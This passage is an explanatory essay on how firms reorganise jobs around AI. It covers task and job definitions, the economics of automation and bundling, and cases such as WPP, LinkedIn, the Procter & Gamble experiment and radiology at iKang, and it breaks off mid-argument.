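# How firms reorganise around AI: from fixed jobs to task-based work, and what happens to workers

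## What a job is, and what it means to reorganise one around AI

Most employers divide their work into jobs, each with a title, a pay rate and a written or unwritten description of what its holder does. Artificial intelligence has begun to take over parts of that work, and some firms have responded by changing the jobs themselves. They merge roles, assign people to projects by skill, or cut layers of management. Researchers disagree about whether this is wise and who gains from it. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use the same words, especially "task" and "job", to mean different things.

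### Steps, tasks, jobs and occupations

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) is a theoretical paper on how firms divide work between people and AI. It uses the example of a data scientist who frames a business question, fetches the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. Each of these five activities is a *step*, the smallest unit of work in a production sequence. A *task* is one or more steps that one worker completes as a unit.

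Without AI, each of the five steps is a separate task. Now suppose the data scientist asks an AI system for a report, and the system fetches the data, runs the analysis and writes a draft, which is the only part she checks (an "AI chain", in the paper's vocabulary). The work still has five steps, but she has three tasks: framing the question, getting a sound report from the AI system, and presenting it. Her *job*, the set of tasks her employer assigns to her under one title and pay rate, has not changed on paper.

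The International Labour Organization defines a job roughly as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs or should perform, and the EU training agency Cedefop repeats its definition in its own glossary. The word "should" matters because what people do can diverge from their job descriptions for years.

An *occupation* is a category statisticians use to group jobs whose main tasks are very similar. According to O*NET OnLine, the US government's database of occupations, about 245,900 people worked as data scientists in the United States in 2024. They do not all have that title. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that workers in one occupation may have many different job titles, and that a title alone is sometimes not enough to classify a worker. O*NET lists sixteen tasks for data scientists, including cleaning raw data and reading scientific papers. The list is alphabetical and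 doesn't show the order in which the tasks are done, or which ones a given employer combines in a job.

*The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work that produces output, and a skill as a capability that a worker brings to tasks. A worker can therefore keep all her skills and still lose the tasks she used them on. The older literature usually uses "task" for what Demirer and colleagues call a step.

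### Why firms use fixed jobs

Specialisation is the oldest reason for dividing work into separate jobs. A data scientist who also negotiated supplier contracts would need two bodies of knowledge, and her employer would have to pay for both all day while she used one at a time. Dividing the work avoids this, but people then spend time passing unfinished work to each other (the hand-off cost).

Fixed jobs also make a workforce easier to administer. Job analysis, the practice of recording what each job involves, developed around 1900, according to ERI's *Job Analysis*, a textbook chapter from a pay-data company. Recruiters use the record to decide what to require of applicants, trainers use it to decide what to teach, and pay departments use it to distinguish between jobs. A US government handbook, *Informational Manual, Industrial Job Evaluation Systems*, called careful classification of workers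 by their work "a basic requisite for the orderly and economic operation" of an industrial organisation. Fixed jobs also make it clear who is accountable, so when a figure in a report is wrong, the manager knows whose report it was.

Efficiency was only one reason fixed jobs spread. Unions, personnel specialists and above all the wartime government's control of manpower pushed American industrial firms towards formal personnel systems, which spread quickly between 1939 and 1946. In public employment, the Niskanen Center's *The Standardization Cycle* (2026) traces a long line of classification schemes and credits Ismar Baruch, who wrote a 1941 history of the subject, with an important part in developing the Classification Act of 1949. From the 1950s, most public and private organisations paid people largely according to their job.

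This history affects how soon we should expect AI to change jobs. If costs alone gave jobs their present shape, a technology that changes those costs should change the jobs fairly soon. But jobs can stay the same despite large changes in costs if law, bargaining and pay administration also shaped them.

### The task-based model of automation

The standard economic account of automation analyses the tasks that make up jobs. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, use the example of a smartphone. The tasks include designing the phone, making the battery and the screen, assembling the parts, checking them, managing the stock and selling the result. The firm can assign each task to skilled workers, less skilled workers or machines, and its choice affects only the cost of the task. A worker's cost is her hourly wage divided by how much of the task she completes in an hour. A machine's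 cost is calculated the same way, and the firm chooses whichever is cheapest.

A firm will not necessarily use a machine for a task just because the machine can do it. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which relied heavily on robots in its Japanese plants but used them far less in India, where the robots were just as capable but wages were about a tenth as high.

Technology can change this division of work in several ways:

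- It can make workers better at a task they keep. A better drill speeds up drilling and nothing else.
- It can improve a machine at a task the machine already does, as when new inventory software replaces old.
- It can take a task over from people, which is what economists mean by automation.
- It can create tasks for people that did not exist before.

Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish these because they affect pay differently. In their model, new tasks for workers always raise wages. Automation can lower the real wages of the people it displaces, because they crowd into work they are less good at. It also makes the automated task cheaper, so firms use more of it, which raises the value of the human tasks around it. Either effect can be larger. A tool that only makes workers faster at their existing tasks can also cut their pay, especially if demand for those tasks grows little as they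 get cheaper, so "augmentation" doesn't always benefit workers.

The model has some empirical support. Comparing 500 demographic groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that when a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell 12% relative to other groups and its hours per person fell 8.2%. A 10% increase in new tasks was associated with an 8.5% relative rise in wages and 26% more hours. The estimates show that it matters who does which task, but because they compare demographic groups rather than jobs inside firms, they don't show whether any employer reorganised jobs. The period also ended before generative AI.

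A job is made up of tasks, and those tasks can change while the job title stays the same. Airport gate agents kept their title, for example, when machines took over printing boarding passes and assigning seats, and software began helping them find other flights for stranded passengers. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) call such a change in a job's tasks "job transformation", as opposed to displacement, and their model implies that it causes large gains and losses in earnings.

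The standard model treats tasks as independent and ignores how they are grouped into jobs, but employers do not hire for tasks one at a time. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labour markets price jobs, not tasks, so the effect of AI depends on how costly it is to separate a job's tasks. They call a job a weak bundle if its tasks can be separated at low cost and a strong bundle if they cannot. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the American research group EIG, accepts the task list as the right starting point but warns against crossing off the tasks exposed to AI and treating the remainder as what is left of the job, because the remaining tasks may expand and new ones may appear.

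### Four changes that people run together

A firm that announces it is "reorganising around AI" may mean any of four things.

Reorganising around AI may only mean that people use it inside unchanged jobs. The data scientist keeps her duties, title and pay, and the draft takes less time. Many of the best-known experiments study only this kind of change. Autor's lecture slides from March 2026, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor 2026), describe a 2023 experiment in which Noy and Zhang gave some of 453 college-educated professionals access to ChatGPT for a writing assignment. Average time fell from 27 minutes to 17 and graders scored the results higher, but nobody's job changed. Demirer and colleagues call this the short run, in which the firm takes jobs and wages as given and chooses only where to use AI.

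*Job redesign* means changing which tasks a continuing job contains. A data scientist, for example, might stop fetching data and spend the time with the managers who act on her findings, or she might take on the work of a business analyst whose post the firm has closed. Demirer and colleagues do not predict whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower. In their model, AI lowers both the cost of keeping many tasks in one job and the cost of splitting them up, so which effect is larger has to be measured.

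Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that AI can regroup tasks into different jobs without automating any of them, by reducing the context lost between workers. For example, if an AI summary lets a colleague pick up an analysis halfway through, the firm can divide the tasks between the two workers differently, even though people still do every step. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) builds on the same idea.

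*Task-based organisation* is a bigger step than redesigning a job. The employer assigns people to tasks or projects by skill and availability, not by a fixed job description. On Monday the data scientist fetches data for the marketing team, and on Thursday she presents somebody else's analysis to the finance director because she knows how and has the afternoon free. A redesign changes the boundary of her job, but under task-based organisation the employer no longer uses that boundary to decide who does what. Her mix of work over a year might even stay the same.

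Removing a layer of management doesn't necessarily change the data scientist's tasks. If the firm abolishes the post of team leader, she reports to a director instead, and the director's *span of control*, the number of people who report directly to one manager, might rise from eight to twenty. But the team leader also did some scheduling and checking. If that work now falls to the data scientist, the firm has redesigned her job too, perhaps without anyone having decided to.

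The four can happen together. In the newsletter *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy argues that a firm that rebuilds itself around a new technology has to change what people do, where one job ends and the next begins, how it pays and who reports to whom, all at once. If profits then rise, it is very hard to tell which change was responsible.

### Exposure, adoption and reorganisation

Researchers seldom see these changes happen, so they rely on indirect measures. The most common is *exposure*, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not firms or workers use it for them. If raters judge that AI can help with three of the data scientist's five tasks (fetching, analysing and drafting), her exposure is three fifths, even if her employer bans AI.

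Jobs with high scores can also change in opposite ways. Autor contrasts ride-hailing, where technology replaced the drivers' expertise but not their labour, with accounting, where it took over the supporting tasks and left accountants with the expert work.

*Adoption* is a firm's actual use of AI or spending on it. Exposure does not lead to use at a fixed rate. Demirer and colleagues compared exposure ratings with data on the tasks people use AI for. They found that among workflows with equal exposure, AI did a smaller share of the steps when the exposed steps were scattered through the sequence.

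Surveys of employees and surveys of company budgets can also give different figures for AI adoption. Two months after Noy and Zhang's experiment, 42% of the participants who had received ChatGPT, and 27% of the others, had used it in their own jobs during the past week, possibly without their employers' involvement.

*Reorganisation*, meaning a change in jobs, staffing or management layers, is the hardest to see. Autor explained in his 2013 essay that occupational databases measure it poorly because they list the same tasks for everyone in an occupation and are updated slowly. This gap is serious because German surveys that asked workers what they do showed that most of the change in tasks between 1979 and 1999 took place within detailed occupations, rather than through some occupations growing and others shrinking.

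Job advertisements are more up to date but have problems of their own. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job ads, found technical duties appearing more and more often alongside coordination, documentation and compliance. The study warns against concluding that jobs are getting broader, since phrases about coordination and reporting are among the most formulaic in job ads, and two duties listed together may be boilerplate. *Hiring reallocation*, a change in which jobs a firm recruits for, can also be mistaken for job redesign. If a firm stops recruiting junior data scientists and recruits only senior ones, its average ad changes while the content of each job stays the same.

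For these reasons, a finding about one measure should not be treated as a finding about another. A fall in employment in exposed occupations does not show that employers there had adopted AI, and faster growth at firms that adopt AI does not show that they changed anyone's duties. Nor does a disappointing result from adoption show what redesign would have achieved. Steam, electricity and the computer brought modest gains at first and larger ones once firms had rebuilt production around them. Autor said in March 2026, of whether AI requires organisational change of that kind: "We know almost nothing about this so far".

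### Three views of the shift

Advocates of task-based organisation argue that once AI has taken over parts of many jobs, firms should give the remaining work to whoever has the skill and time for it. Economists who study how tasks fit together reply that most jobs group their tasks for good reason, and that breaking them up often costs more than it saves. Critics concerned with working conditions argue that looser roles harm workers, whether or not they benefit the firm.

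The disagreement is about how much is lost when one person's tasks are split among several people, and whether firms that have reorganised jobs do better than firms that have only bought AI software. It is also about what happens to the work of managers who leave, whose employment and pay rise or fall, and whether the people who remain have more to do and less control over it. If they do, another question is whether having a say in the change would have made a difference.

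## The case for organising work by task instead of by job

The case for organising work by task starts from the gap between job descriptions and the work people now do. In *AI is rewriting the rules of job titles*, Grainger (2026) quotes Josh Bersin, who runs a research and advisory firm for HR departments. Bersin wants companies to organise work around the outcomes they want and the skills those outcomes require, instead of around fixed roles. He thinks they can do this now because AI lets them break work into smaller pieces and divide these between people and AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of actions on their own.

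Two claims about AI support organising work by task. The first is that tasks now change faster than anyone can rewrite job descriptions. In Human Resources Director's *Redesigning roles for AI* (2026), Kate Jolly of the employment-software firm Employment Hero says her company tells staff to expect their roles to keep changing and hires people who are comfortable with that. The second is that AI lets one person work across several specialisms. In Miro's *The full-stack builder and the new shape of the product organization*, Tomer Cohen, LinkedIn's longtime product chief, says of the boundaries between functions that "the lines do not make sense anymore", and that many of LinkedIn's best people had already begun to ignore them.

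Another argument is that firms gain little from AI if they leave jobs unchanged. Employment Hero began by giving its staff AI tools and training. They became 10 to 20% faster at their existing tasks, which according to Jolly saved little time for what the tools cost. She says that if AI saves people four hours a week and no manager decides how to use that time, they fill it with busy work. A firm that knows who is free and what they can do could assign them to a project that needs help. This is the most persuasive part of the case, because it holds even if AI never enables a designer to do an engineer's work.

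Most of the people who make these arguments advise firms on reorganising, sell software for it or run the departments that carry it out. They know the practical details well, but they have mostly described their own experience rather than provided measured results.

### How a firm would do it

Each adviser describes parts of the procedure, which together form a sequence. The firm records what its staff do, divides the tasks between people and AI, and groups its job titles into broad roles. It then builds a database of skills and availability, staffs projects from it, and changes pay and promotion to match.

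Consultants used to record tasks by asking employees to fill in forms about a typical week. Vendors now sell software for this. One vendor, Reejig, lists 77 tasks and 225 subtasks for an HR business partner, a type of personnel specialist, according to the Josh Bersin Company's *Reejig Launches Work Architecture Platform To Speed Transition to AI* (2025). Such records may describe the job on paper rather than the work people do. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, extracted 2.7 million tasks from UK Civil Service job advertisements. They warn that employers write advertisements to attract applicants and tend to leave out routine administration, which is the work AI is most likely to take. The number of tasks also depends on who lists them, since a language model found twelve on average in the same 200 job descriptions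 where a human reviewer found eight.

To sort the tasks, Employment Hero asks each business unit to imagine rebuilding its function from scratch with unlimited AI. The unit lists what it must deliver, then decides which deliverables suit AI and which suit people. Other firms rely on exposure scores, but these vary with the scorer. When fifteen Civil Service specialists in AI tools scored the same 71 tasks, they disagreed substantially. Ledingham and colleagues averaged the scores of eight AI models to get a steadier measure, but they also found that replacing a model with its earlier version changed the ranking of roles more than replacing it with a rival's current model. A firm that divides its work according to this year's scores may have to divide it again next year.

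Grouping titles into broad roles is supposed to let people move around without changing jobs. In the Civil Service data, about 65% of the variation in exposure to AI was among tasks within individual roles, while profession and grade together explained only 4%. This suggests the advocates are right that titles are a poor guide to what people do. But broad roles are likely to be an even poorer guide, and a firm that manages by them loses the detail it has collected about tasks.

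The skills database has to show managers who can do what, how well, and when they are free, but it goes out of date quickly. If our data scientist presented to a finance director once, two years ago, her entry will look the same as if she did it every week. Aaron Olman, co-founder of the consultancy People On Point, told Grainger that such tools need regular updates and human judgement about who fits. The skills themselves also need updating. Drew Holler, the personnel chief of the American housebuilder Lennar, says in Fore (2026), *Fortune 500 Chief People Officers say AI has killed org charts*, that the company will provide tools and training but that "you, as an individual, have to upskill".

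Project leaders then list the skills a project needs and draw people from across the firm. Software can do the matching. Daniel Hulme, founder of the AI company Satalia, supplied a system that assigns 5,000 auditors at the accounting firm PwC in Britain. In Mi3's *‘An entirely fluid workforce’*, he warns that a system designed only to keep people busy may take them away from clients who know them, leave no time for training and drive them out of the company. He recommends balancing several kinds of measure, including money, staff wellbeing and clients' interests, but accepts that most companies are not set up for that.

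Firms also need to make clear who can decide what. Paul Cheek, an MIT professor, proposes replacing the org chart with a constantly updated map of who can use which systems, spend from which budgets and expect to be consulted on which projects. He has made a prototype, but he told Stoller (2026), in *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like*, that he had not yet found a company using such a map.

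Pay and promotion come last and may be the hardest to change. The Josh Bersin Company's *Fixing Your Job Architecture* (2021) points out that job titles and levels affect almost every personnel decision. A firm that drops them therefore needs a replacement. If the data scientist spends the year on nine projects under nine leaders, someone still has to assess her whole year's work. Olman advises firms to spell out pay, accountability and progression, and to watch for "title deflation", in which staff lose status on paper as the company grows.

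### WPP: from 55,000 titles to 600 roles

The advocates' favourite example is WPP, the British advertising group. By Bersin's account in Grainger, it had 55,000 job titles for about 100,000 employees. Its board wanted higher productivity, so the company used AI to map employees' daily work and then consolidated the titles into 600 broad roles that cover 85% of the workforce, an average of about 140 people per role.

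Sources differ on the starting figure. Bersin gives 60,000 titles in his podcast *How WPP, The World’s Leading Ad Agency, Is Transforming Itself With AI*, and his firm's article on Reejig, which helped with the project, gives 65,000 jobs. WPP was an outlier on any of these counts. The median organisation in a benchmark by the consultancy Deloitte (2023) had one title for every five employees. WPP could therefore have done part of this simplification without AI, and it was overdue.

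It is less clear whether the new roles changed anyone's work. Bersin says the project prepared jobs for the company's WPP Open AI platform, helped people find new positions, and showed where to spend on personnel. BriefGlance's *The End of the Job Description* credits it with capacity gains of "up to 25%", but that is the vendor's best-case figure, and it measures capacity rather than output. A shorter list of titles may make job redesign and task-based organisation easier, but it doesn't count as either under the definitions used here.

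WPP intended to go further. In 2023 Hulme, by then its AI chief, planned to assign all its staff across its agencies by skill, using digital profiles that each worker would approve or correct. Some agencies already used the system, and he expected the full change to take about five years. One obstacle was earn-outs, payments to an acquired agency's former owners that depend on its later results. These presumably give the agency good reason to keep its best people to itself.

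The company's business then declined. *WPP’s sweeping restructure could save £500 million* (Birchall, 2026) describes a profit warning, the loss of Coca-Cola's North American account and a fall out of the FTSE 100 index of Britain's largest listed companies. Headcount dropped from 108,044 in 2024 to 98,655 at the end of 2025. A new chief executive is now merging the agencies into four units, and the company plans further job cuts, mainly in personnel and finance. According to HRKatha, the finance chief said most of the savings will come from staff costs. Advertising groups have been losing work to clients who use AI themselves, so the decline doesn't show that the 600 roles failed, but WPP isn't proof that the method works either. In July 2026 one of its personnel chiefs, Marie-Claire Barker, was still trying to get 90,000 people to "unlearn" their loyalty to separate agencies, and was still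 building ways for them to move between disciplines.

### One title for everyone

Some AI laboratories already seem to have completed the move from fixed jobs to task-based work. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a former senior vice-president and a recent intern may both have the title "member of technical staff". According to Caelan Wilkie-Rogers of Revelio Labs, a firm that analyses job postings and LinkedIn profiles, 75% of staff at Thinking Machines Lab hold the title, as do about half at Reflection, 33% at Anthropic and 30% at OpenAI (*AI labs are giving everyone the same title*, Human Resources Director, 2026). The number of Americans with the title has risen by almost 50% since 2023, partly because these companies have hired so many people.

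Wilkie-Rogers isn't certain why the labs like it. He says they want researchers to do engineering and engineers to do research, which fits the advocates' case, and that AI is quickly changing what any job involves. He also suspects a shared San Francisco culture that plays down the individual, and a wish to hide what each person does from rival recruiters. That last motive is unrelated to how a firm organises its work.

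Employees who share the title can also differ in rank and pay inside the company. From conversations with people at Anthropic, Wilkie-Rogers understands that employees there still have levels and pay bands. Oracle, which has used the title for longer, puts "senior" or "principal" in front of it. So the labs have kept the part of the fixed job that decides pay, but their titles no longer tell outsiders what someone does. The practice is decent evidence that broad technical jobs can work in young, fast-growing companies full of sought-after specialists, but not that those companies assign people task by task.

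Firms tried looser structures than this long before generative AI. In 1991 the Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon abolished departments and most titles at its head office. Employees chose their projects, often several at once, and project leaders competed for staff. The company recovered from a difficult period and brought out new products faster, but from 1996 it moved back towards a conventional structure. The economist Nicolai Foss, who studied the case, blamed much of the retreat on senior managers who kept intervening in projects that staff thought were theirs. Better matching software would have helped project leaders find people, but it would not have settled who could overrule those leaders. The American shoe retailer Zappos replaced its managers with a system of self-management called holacracy, and in 2015 it offered severance pay to anyone who did not want to stay. About 18% of staff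 took it, though not all of them because of holacracy.

### Merging product, design and engineering

Software companies traditionally split product work among a product manager, who decides what the product should do, a designer and several kinds of engineer. LinkedIn has merged these jobs more openly than most. Satya Nadella, chief executive of its parent company Microsoft, said in remarks posted by rari (2026), an anonymous Substack writer, that LinkedIn had turned its product managers, designers, front-end engineers and back-end engineers into "full-stack builders". With the help of AI agents, a builder researches an idea, specifies and designs the product, writes the code and brings it to market.

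Lenny's Newsletter's *Why LinkedIn is turning PMs into AI-powered "full stack builders"* reports that LinkedIn created a formal title and career ladder for builders, open to people from any function. The company also replaced its trainee scheme for product managers with one that teaches coding, design and product management together. This is job redesign, because builders still have a job, although a wider one.

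The argument for organising work by task is that it reduces the burden of hand-offs. Cohen says that in a large company, every step from research to launch creates further steps. If one person can take an idea most of the way, the work changes hands less often.

Little is known about the results. First MRR, in a summary of a podcast about the programme, says that early users save hours every week with no loss of quality and that top performers are the most enthusiastic. The reported savings are therefore weaker evidence for the programme, since people who were already good and keen would probably have done well in any arrangement. A fair test would compare teams that merged their roles with similar teams that did not.

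Elsewhere, the merger can be little more than an announcement. Gothelf (2026), in *How to manage the inevitable mess of running a company*, describes two relatives who work at firms of about 100 and 4,000 people. Both firms are combining design and product management into one role, which one calls "creator" and the other "builder". Neither firm had worked out how the role would run in practice, and both relatives dislike the idea. So does Andrew Ambrosino of OpenAI, who called abolishing the product role "a terrible idea" and compared it to thinking that anyone who can use Excel could work in finance. He objects that access to a tool does not give someone the judgement of the specialist who normally uses it.

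### Can one person with AI cover two specialisms?

A field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble tested something close to this. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 791 research and development (R&D) and commercial employees, who spent a day between May and July 2024 on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, and with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair combined one R&D specialist with one commercial specialist, as the company's early-stage teams do. Those assigned to use AI had an hour's training beforehand. Expert judges then scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

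| Who wrote the proposal | Proposals | Average quality compared with one person without AI | Share among the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | baseline | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 standard deviations | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 standard deviations | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two specialists without it. AI raised the marks of people working alone by 0.37 standard deviations, or about 9.6%. Adding AI to a pair did not significantly raise its average mark.

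AI narrowed the difference between the specialisms. R&D staff working alone without AI proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but with AI, judges rated the two groups' proposals as similarly technical. The more balanced proposals were no worse. Employees who seldom did product development also gained. Working alone with AI, they scored 0.32 standard deviations above similar colleagues working alone without it, while pairs of them without AI scored hardly any better than one person.

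This is the advocates' best evidence, and it supports the claim that AI loosens functional boundaries. But many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in what they submitted, so the similarity may partly reflect what the tool tends to write rather than what a commercial manager can now do with technical questions. Participants also had to choose one of their own five ideas to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so only about 37% of the time, so a specialist colleague was apparently still useful for judging ideas. Only pairs with AI were significantly more likely than a lone worker without it to produce a proposal in the top tenth, which should concern a firm that plans to replace the pair with one builder.

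The task was also favourable, because participants only wrote up early ideas in a day and nobody had to make the product, answer for its safety or sell it. The company changed no one's job. The experiment is therefore evidence about what an individual can do with AI, but only indirect evidence about whether a firm should permanently merge two jobs.

### Asking AI to redesign the jobs

AI might be able to plan task-based organisation if doing so by hand is too laborious. Ledingham and colleagues tried this by asking a language model to redesign 10,000 Civil Service roles in which AI could do much of the work, but far more of some tasks than others. They told the model to remove whatever AI could now do, replace it with better tasks and fill any time left over. The Civil Service put none of the proposals into effect, and no managers or postholders checked them.

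The model changed at least one task in 96% of the roles but replaced only 12% of the original tasks. The average share of a role that AI could do barely moved, from 45.6% to 44.7%. Administration fell from 30% of working time to 24.6%, and assurance work, such as checking and approving, rose from 8.7% to 14.5%. Two thirds of the replacement tasks explicitly involved reviewing AI output, whatever the profession, so the redesigned roles became more alike. Where the changes freed time, about 2.7 hours a week on average, the model mostly filled it with trackers, summaries and routine monitoring, so Jolly's warning about busy work seems to apply when a model redesigns roles too. AI could do more of this new work than of the tasks the postholder had kept.

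When the researchers told the model to add only work that AI could not already do well, the share of additions involving direct contact with people, such as coaching and helping court users, rose from about 23% to 44%. The roles as a whole still changed little, because the additions took up only about 3% of working time.

The researchers gave the model 80 teams with 1,256 posts and had it remove one post from each, which cut headcount by 6.4%. The number of distinct roles fell by 18%, from 603 to 496, because the model merged overlapping roles in 66 of the teams. It never removed a post from a senior role, though 54 of the teams had one. Junior posts fell by 13.6% and senior posts rose slightly. This is awkward for a firm that also wants experienced people to check AI output, because people gain that experience in junior posts.

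The merging gives less support for broad roles than it appears to, because the researchers set up the exercise in a way that made merging easy. Some of the overlap may come from departments reusing the same advertisement templates. The researchers also assumed that people could take over one another's work with no loss of productivity, and they left out the cost of coordinating them.

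## The case that most jobs hold together

Economists who study how tasks fit together see those two omitted costs as the main reason jobs exist. If people could take over one another's work without loss and coordinating them were free, a firm could buy an hour of data fetching from one person and twenty minutes of presenting from another instead of employing a data scientist. Most firms hire one person for the whole job, presumably because splitting it up would cost them something.

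Garicano and colleagues ask when a firm can take a task out of a job and give it to AI. Demirer and colleagues ask which steps AI should do, and where one job should end and the next begin. Both groups object to predicting a job's future from its exposure score. But neither has shown that jobs will keep their present boundaries, and parts of the theory suggest they won't.

### What makes a bundle strong

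CIO's *AI threatens jobs that can be ‘unbundled’* (2026) lists three reasons from Garicano, Li and Wu's paper why a job's tasks may be expensive to separate: one person has to accept liability for all the tasks, the tasks require shared context, or doing one task makes the worker better at another.

Accounting shows how legal liability can hold a job together. In *The task is not the job*, an essay in his newsletter Silicon Continent, Garicano contrasts accountants with bookkeeping clerks. Clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, which software can do without them. Accountants apply tax law to particular clients and sign audits that banks and regulators rely on, and they are legally responsible for those audits. In 2013 the researchers Frey and Osborne estimated a 94% probability that the work of accountants and auditors would be automated. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects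 the number of accountants and auditors to grow by 5% through 2034 and the number of clerks to fall by 6%.

A data scientist who presents somebody else's analysis because she has the afternoon free lacks shared context. She knows how to present, but she doesn't know why the finance director asked the question, which figures the analyst distrusted or what the team tried first. Somebody has to tell her, which takes up both people's time.

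Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) illustrates learning across tasks with a programmer who used to spend half her time writing code and half debugging it. People are better at debugging code they wrote themselves, which is why "coder" and "debugger" aren't separate jobs. Suppose each half took four hours, and AI now does the writing. If debugging unfamiliar code takes her six hours, the firm saves two hours, not four. If it takes eight, the firm saves nothing, even though AI has automated half the job.

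Junior staff have traditionally done menial work in exchange for training, and AI now does more of that work. In Garicano and Luis Rayo's model of this exchange, an apprenticeship is sure to remain at least as profitable as before if a graduate working with AI is worth more than about 2.7 times what AI produces alone. Below that ratio, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI may end it altogether. Autor (2026) raises a similar worry in *LAIbor Economics* about whether people can acquire judgement without the grunt work. A firm that removes routine tasks from junior jobs may therefore break up a bundle of work and training whose value would have appeared only years later.

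### The two-task model

The model in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* has only two tasks. AI can help a worker with one of them inside her existing job, or it can do that task alone while a person does the other.

In a weak bundle, AI takes the task over and the human job narrows. Whether employment then falls depends on how many new customers a lower price attracts. If workers used to split their day equally between two tasks and AI now does one of them, half as many workers can serve the same number of customers. If the lower price doubles the number of customers, the firm still needs everyone, but if hardly any new customers come, it needs little more than half its workers. Garicano and colleagues therefore expect machines to displace workers in the usual way only where demand is sufficiently inelastic, meaning that a lower price brings in few extra sales. The abstract of the first version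 of their paper, from March 2026, did not mention this condition.

In a strong bundle, AI improves the worker's performance, but a person still sells the whole service. According to the model, this protects jobs and the workers' share of the revenue. Workers may also do their remaining tasks better because they can give them more attention, which EIG calls a "focus mechanism".

Garicano's example of a weak bundle is the travel agent. Customers could book flights online without losing anything they valued, and travel-agent employment in the United States is now more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years. The remaining agents sell planning and advice. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano thinks this happened because machines took over the weak part of the job and left the strong part, but the average would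 also rise if the lowest-paid agents left and nobody else got a raise.

The effect on a job also depends on which tasks are automated. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) describes a comparison by Autor and Neil Thompson of accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Both spent much of their time on arithmetic, tables and spotting discrepancies, which computers took over. Wages then rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks, because their remaining tasks were so different. An exposure score based on the automated tasks would have been much the same for both jobs.

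It is much easier to label a job a weak or strong bundle after seeing what happened to it. Travel agents look like a weak bundle because most of them have gone, and accountants look like a strong one because they are still here. As CIO notes, the paper gives no examples of strong-bundle jobs. In a July 2026 talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano conceded that there is little good research on which bundles will survive. He estimated that a few per cent of jobs are made up of clean, checkable tasks and said that most careers lie in a "messy middle", where bundling protects them. The claim that *most* jobs hold together is therefore an informed judgement, because nobody has rated a large number of jobs for bundle strength in advance and then watched what happened to them.

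### Customer support and radiology

Many customer support enquiries are routine enough for AI, but a firm often can't tell in advance which ones. A customer who calls about a small bug may turn out to have a much worse problem with the account. If the firm could sort calls beforehand, it could send the routine ones to AI, and the bundle would be weak. Otherwise, calls have to pass back and forth between AI and people.

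Yanhui Wu, Garicano's co-author, visited a leading customer-service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years. The firm still needed human agents to recognise what customers weren't saying outright and to prevent exchanges that might end up on social media. A senior manager there said that separating this work from routine work would require "frequent switches between the AI and human modes" and cost too much. This is one manager's account of one firm, and better AI might reduce the cost of these hand-offs.

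Radiology has become the standard example of a strong bundle. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would displace radiologists. Garicano replies that radiologists are now among the best-paid medical specialists and are being hired at record levels, because they also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. A radiologist who has spoken with the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has increased its radiology staff by 55% in a decade.

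But the same occupation can be a much weaker bundle at another employer. iKang, which runs more than 150 health-check centres in China, cut its radiologists from 400 to 160 while reading about as many images as before, up to 8 million a year, according to a case study by Gong, Li and Liu (Jin Li also co-wrote the bundling paper). iKang's radiologists read scans at separate workstations, and a general physician combined their findings with the patient's other results, so the radiologists had never had the broad job that Garicano describes.

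Under the new system, AI marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist then reads the whole scan and decides. The company estimates this halved reading time. The company also moved most of the reading to 16 regional centres, kept mainly its more experienced radiologists and raised their pay. Output per radiologist rose from about 20,000 images a year to about 50,000. Halving the reading time would only double output, so the rest of the increase presumably came from pooling work across branches and from bonuses for reading more. The company says errors and complaints also fell.

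This case is awkward for the theory. Radiologists still read the scans, with help from AI, as the model predicts for a strong bundle, but 240 of the 400 jobs disappeared because the number of scans did not grow. Bundling can ensure that a firm still needs someone, but the number of people it needs depends on demand.

Law may also explain more of what has happened to American radiologists than the nature of their work does. West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, objects that the law forbids patients to use AI in place of a human radiologist. Garicano could accept this, since liability is on his list, but a legislature can undo a bundle that only the law holds together. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Willison (2025), makes a more basic objection. He knows of no single task at which human radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists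 is growing, so he suspects that the idea of a job as a bundle of tasks is incomplete. Few people think they could divide their own job into well-defined tasks that add up to the whole, though they find this easier to believe of jobs they don't know well.

A strong bundle may weaken over time. In his July talk, Garicano called unbundling, rather than automation, the real threat to workers. If coordination gets easier, AI can take over one task after another until little of the job is left. More people can then do the remaining work, and its pay falls.

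### Why AI may get steps that people do better

Demirer and colleagues start from the order in which people do the work. The cost of an AI chain is the time a person spends checking its last output. If the check finds a failure, the AI starts again from the beginning. The expected cost is therefore

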